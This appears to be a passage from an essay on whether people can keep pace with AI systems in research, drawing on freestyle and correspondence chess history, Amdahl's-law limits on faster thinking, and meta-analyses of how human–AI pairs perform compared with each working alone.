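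Yudkowsky thinks people combine their efforts badly because speech is slow. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won an internet game against thousands of people, who voted on each move and had four strong young players to advise them. Yudkowsky expects an AI system to avoid this problem because it would have a "continuous, high-bandwidth interaction with its own onboard cognitive tools".

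The details of that game also support Chollet, however. According to *kasparov versus the world*, another former champion, Anatoly Karpov, had crushed an earlier World Team, and the team that played Kasparov did far better because it had a better system for coordinating. More than 5,000 people voted on a typical move, so the improvement came from the tool and not from the voters getting better at chess.

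The Go example refutes the claim that no single mind can surpass a civilisation's shared tools, but it doesn't show how often this will happen. AlphaGo Zero could find out within seconds whether an idea worked, because the rules of Go fit in a small program, whereas in most sciences someone has to do an experiment to find out.

### Waiting for the world

Suppose a research project takes a person a year: eight months for thinking and writing, and four for laboratory work. A person who uses AI to do the thinking four times faster finishes in six months. An AI system that thinks a hundred times faster than the unaided person finishes in just over four months. It thinks 25 times faster than the person with AI but finishes only about a third sooner. Without the laboratory work, as in pure mathematics, the person with AI would take two months and the AI system about two and a half days.

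The advantage therefore shrinks more when more of the work is waiting. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers with brains that run a thousand times faster but only ordinary computers, and he guesses that progress might speed up 50-fold. By Amdahl's law, this assumes that only about 2% of their working time can't be made faster. If that share were 20%, the gain would be at most fivefold. But the share isn't fixed, because researchers who think quickly would choose smaller and more informative experiments, as Yudkowsky points out.

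Some questions can't be answered yet because the information doesn't exist. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, then forecasting ten days further ahead with the same accuracy requires starting measurements 32 times as accurate, however clever the forecaster is. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that limits of this kind are real, but notes that their existence is no reason to think people are already close to them.

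Sotala also describes a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Chess masters and weather forecasters become experts, while stock brokers and clinical psychologists often do little better than beginners, largely because they get poor feedback on their judgements. AI systems would face the same difficulty in the last two fields. They could pool feedback from thousands of cases at once, which no single psychologist can do, but they would still have to wait ten years to test a treatment whose effects take that long to appear.

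Experiments also settle disagreements that neither people nor AI systems can resolve by thinking. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends deciding in advance when to accept an AI system's recommendation automatically, when a person must review it, and when a physical experiment should decide. The aim is to avoid keeping a person "ceremonially 'in the loop'".

### When people and chess programs played together

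Kasparov recalls in "The Chess Master and the Computer" (*The New York Review of Books*) that he drew two matches against commercial chess programs in 2003. People and machines also have a long record of playing chess as a team. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which a team could be any mixture of people and computers.

People added a great deal to computers' play in the PAL-CSS Freestyle chess tournament. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Only one machine playing alone got that far, and it was no match for a grandmaster with a weaker machine. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, everyone had expected Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, to win easily, but neither of the two versions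 entered reached the quarter-finals.

ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identifies the surprise winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs rated 1685 and 1398, who used three computers. Grandmasters are usually rated about 2500 or higher. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing their computers, which he said made up for the grandmasters' better understanding of chess and other teams' more powerful computers.

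By 2007, chess computers playing alone were catching up with teams of people and computers. A 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of a freestyle tournament (Nickel 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). But a team led by Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the chess program Rybka, won the final, and three more teams of people and computers finished half a point behind (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

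Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and the international federation lets them use chess programs. Before the programs were strong, the best players won by large margins. Hans Berliner finished the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. The player who wrote *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* won a North American tournament as late as 1996 with nine more wins than losses.

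Most of the skill that used to separate correspondence chess players no longer makes a difference. In the 32nd world championship, which Jon Edwards of New Jersey won in 2022, only the player in last place won or lost more than two games. A poster in the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio* ran a few of that player's losses through Stockfish, a leading chess program, and found that the final positions were even, so he had probably lost for reasons unrelated to chess.

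The many draws don't quite prove that the person adds nothing. Chess is probably a draw with best play, so a person who improved a strong program slightly might still be unable to beat another strong program. Players also make fewer mistakes than they used to in games without computers. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches.

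In the forum post *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) passes on the writer Gwern Branwen's prediction that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years, because the person soon becomes a liability. A commenter objected that chess, where both players see everything and choose from a limited set of moves, is a poor guide to other work. Branwen replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen drew general lessons from chess while teams of people and machines were still winning. That is a fair reply to Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't answer the objection.

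### Experiments on human–AI pairs

Experiments outside chess suggest that the objection has some merit. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Most pairs made decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and the person nearly always made the final choice. The experiments ended in 2023, so few involved generative AI.

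The same three researchers have since automated the work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that finds new experiments with generative AI, reads them and updates the averages. The table gives results from both papers as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 |
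| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

If scores follow a normal curve, a *g* of +0.53 means that the average human–AI pair did better than about 70% of people working alone. AI therefore helps people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better still alone.

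In the 2024 analysis, the pair beat both the person and the AI system working alone when the person was the better of the two (+0.46), but did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better (−0.54). In one set of experiments, AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. With pictures of birds, the AI system was 73% accurate, people 81%, and the two together 90%.

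A made-up breakdown shows how a person and an AI system together could do worse than the system alone. Suppose a person sees the system's verdicts on 100 hotel reviews, 73 of them correct, and overrules 20. If the system was wrong about eight of those and right about twelve, the pair gets 73 + 8 − 12 = 69 correct. To improve on the system, people have to recognise its mistakes, and those who are weaker at the task are usually weaker at this too.

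Pairs of people and AI systems did better at creating something, such as a text or a picture, than at deciding between options. For creation tasks, the 2024 analysis found a gain of 0.19 over the better of the person or the AI system alone, but this came from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Dividing the work may also help. Only three of the early experiments gave the person and the AI system separate parts of the task, but pairs that did so performed better in the 2026 analysis. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

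*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the experiments in the 2024 analysis and suggests that people and AI systems do better together when people find out whether their decisions were right and the AI system explains its own. If so, some of the poor results come from giving people no chance to learn when to trust the system. This paper also compares existing experiments, so it gives a reason to test the idea but doesn't measure the effect directly.

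The newer analysis also has weaknesses. Fewer than a tenth of its 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested AI alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. A second AI system, built on another company's models, mostly agreed with the first, but nobody has measured how many mistakes the agents made.

These experiments are also short and score only the output. They don't measure whether a person learns why the AI system's answer is right, or whether the person would have noticed a month later that the question was wrong. The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI system could do alone, where working together might be most useful.

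### Keeping up, following, or losing track

People with AI tools might keep up with AI systems working alone. They might fall behind in speed but still understand the results that matter to them, or they might fall behind in both speed and understanding. The outcome could differ by field.

The best evidence that people were keeping up would be human-AI pairs that beat the AI system alone on tasks where the system is already stronger than people, and that continue to do so as models improve. The freestyle chess teams did this for a few years, but in the 2026 analysis, pairs on average did not. People could also keep up in fields where experiments take most of the time, because faster thinking would save little time there. Research in those fields would then go about as fast with people in charge as without them.

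If people can still understand AI results but can't keep up with them, the backlog of unexplained results will grow, as Tao expects. It will also grow if people are losing the ability to understand them, so we can't tell from its size which is happening. A better test would be to draw important results at random, give each to a capable team with plenty of time and AI help, and ask the team why the result holds, what would change under other assumptions, and where the mistake is in a doctored version. The random draw matters because mathematicians choose which proofs to digest and naturally start with the easier ones. The unit distance proof was unusually short, and the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero saw only ideas that the researchers had selected as teachable.

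Repeated failure on such a test would suggest that people are falling behind in comprehension as well as speed, particularly if the teams could not find mistakes planted in an AI system's explanation. The chess ending with two bishops against a knight already looks like a small example of this. It is weak evidence, because few people have had a practical reason to understand that ending, and a better explanation could turn up later.

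People may not need to understand everything. An engineer using a theorem needs to know when it applies, but may never need the proof. A regulator deciding whether to approve an AI-designed drug needs to know why the trial's result should hold for patients who were not in it. If the best explanations AI systems can give still leave the regulator unable to say why it should, people have fallen behind on something they need to understand, even if every patient in the trial recovered.
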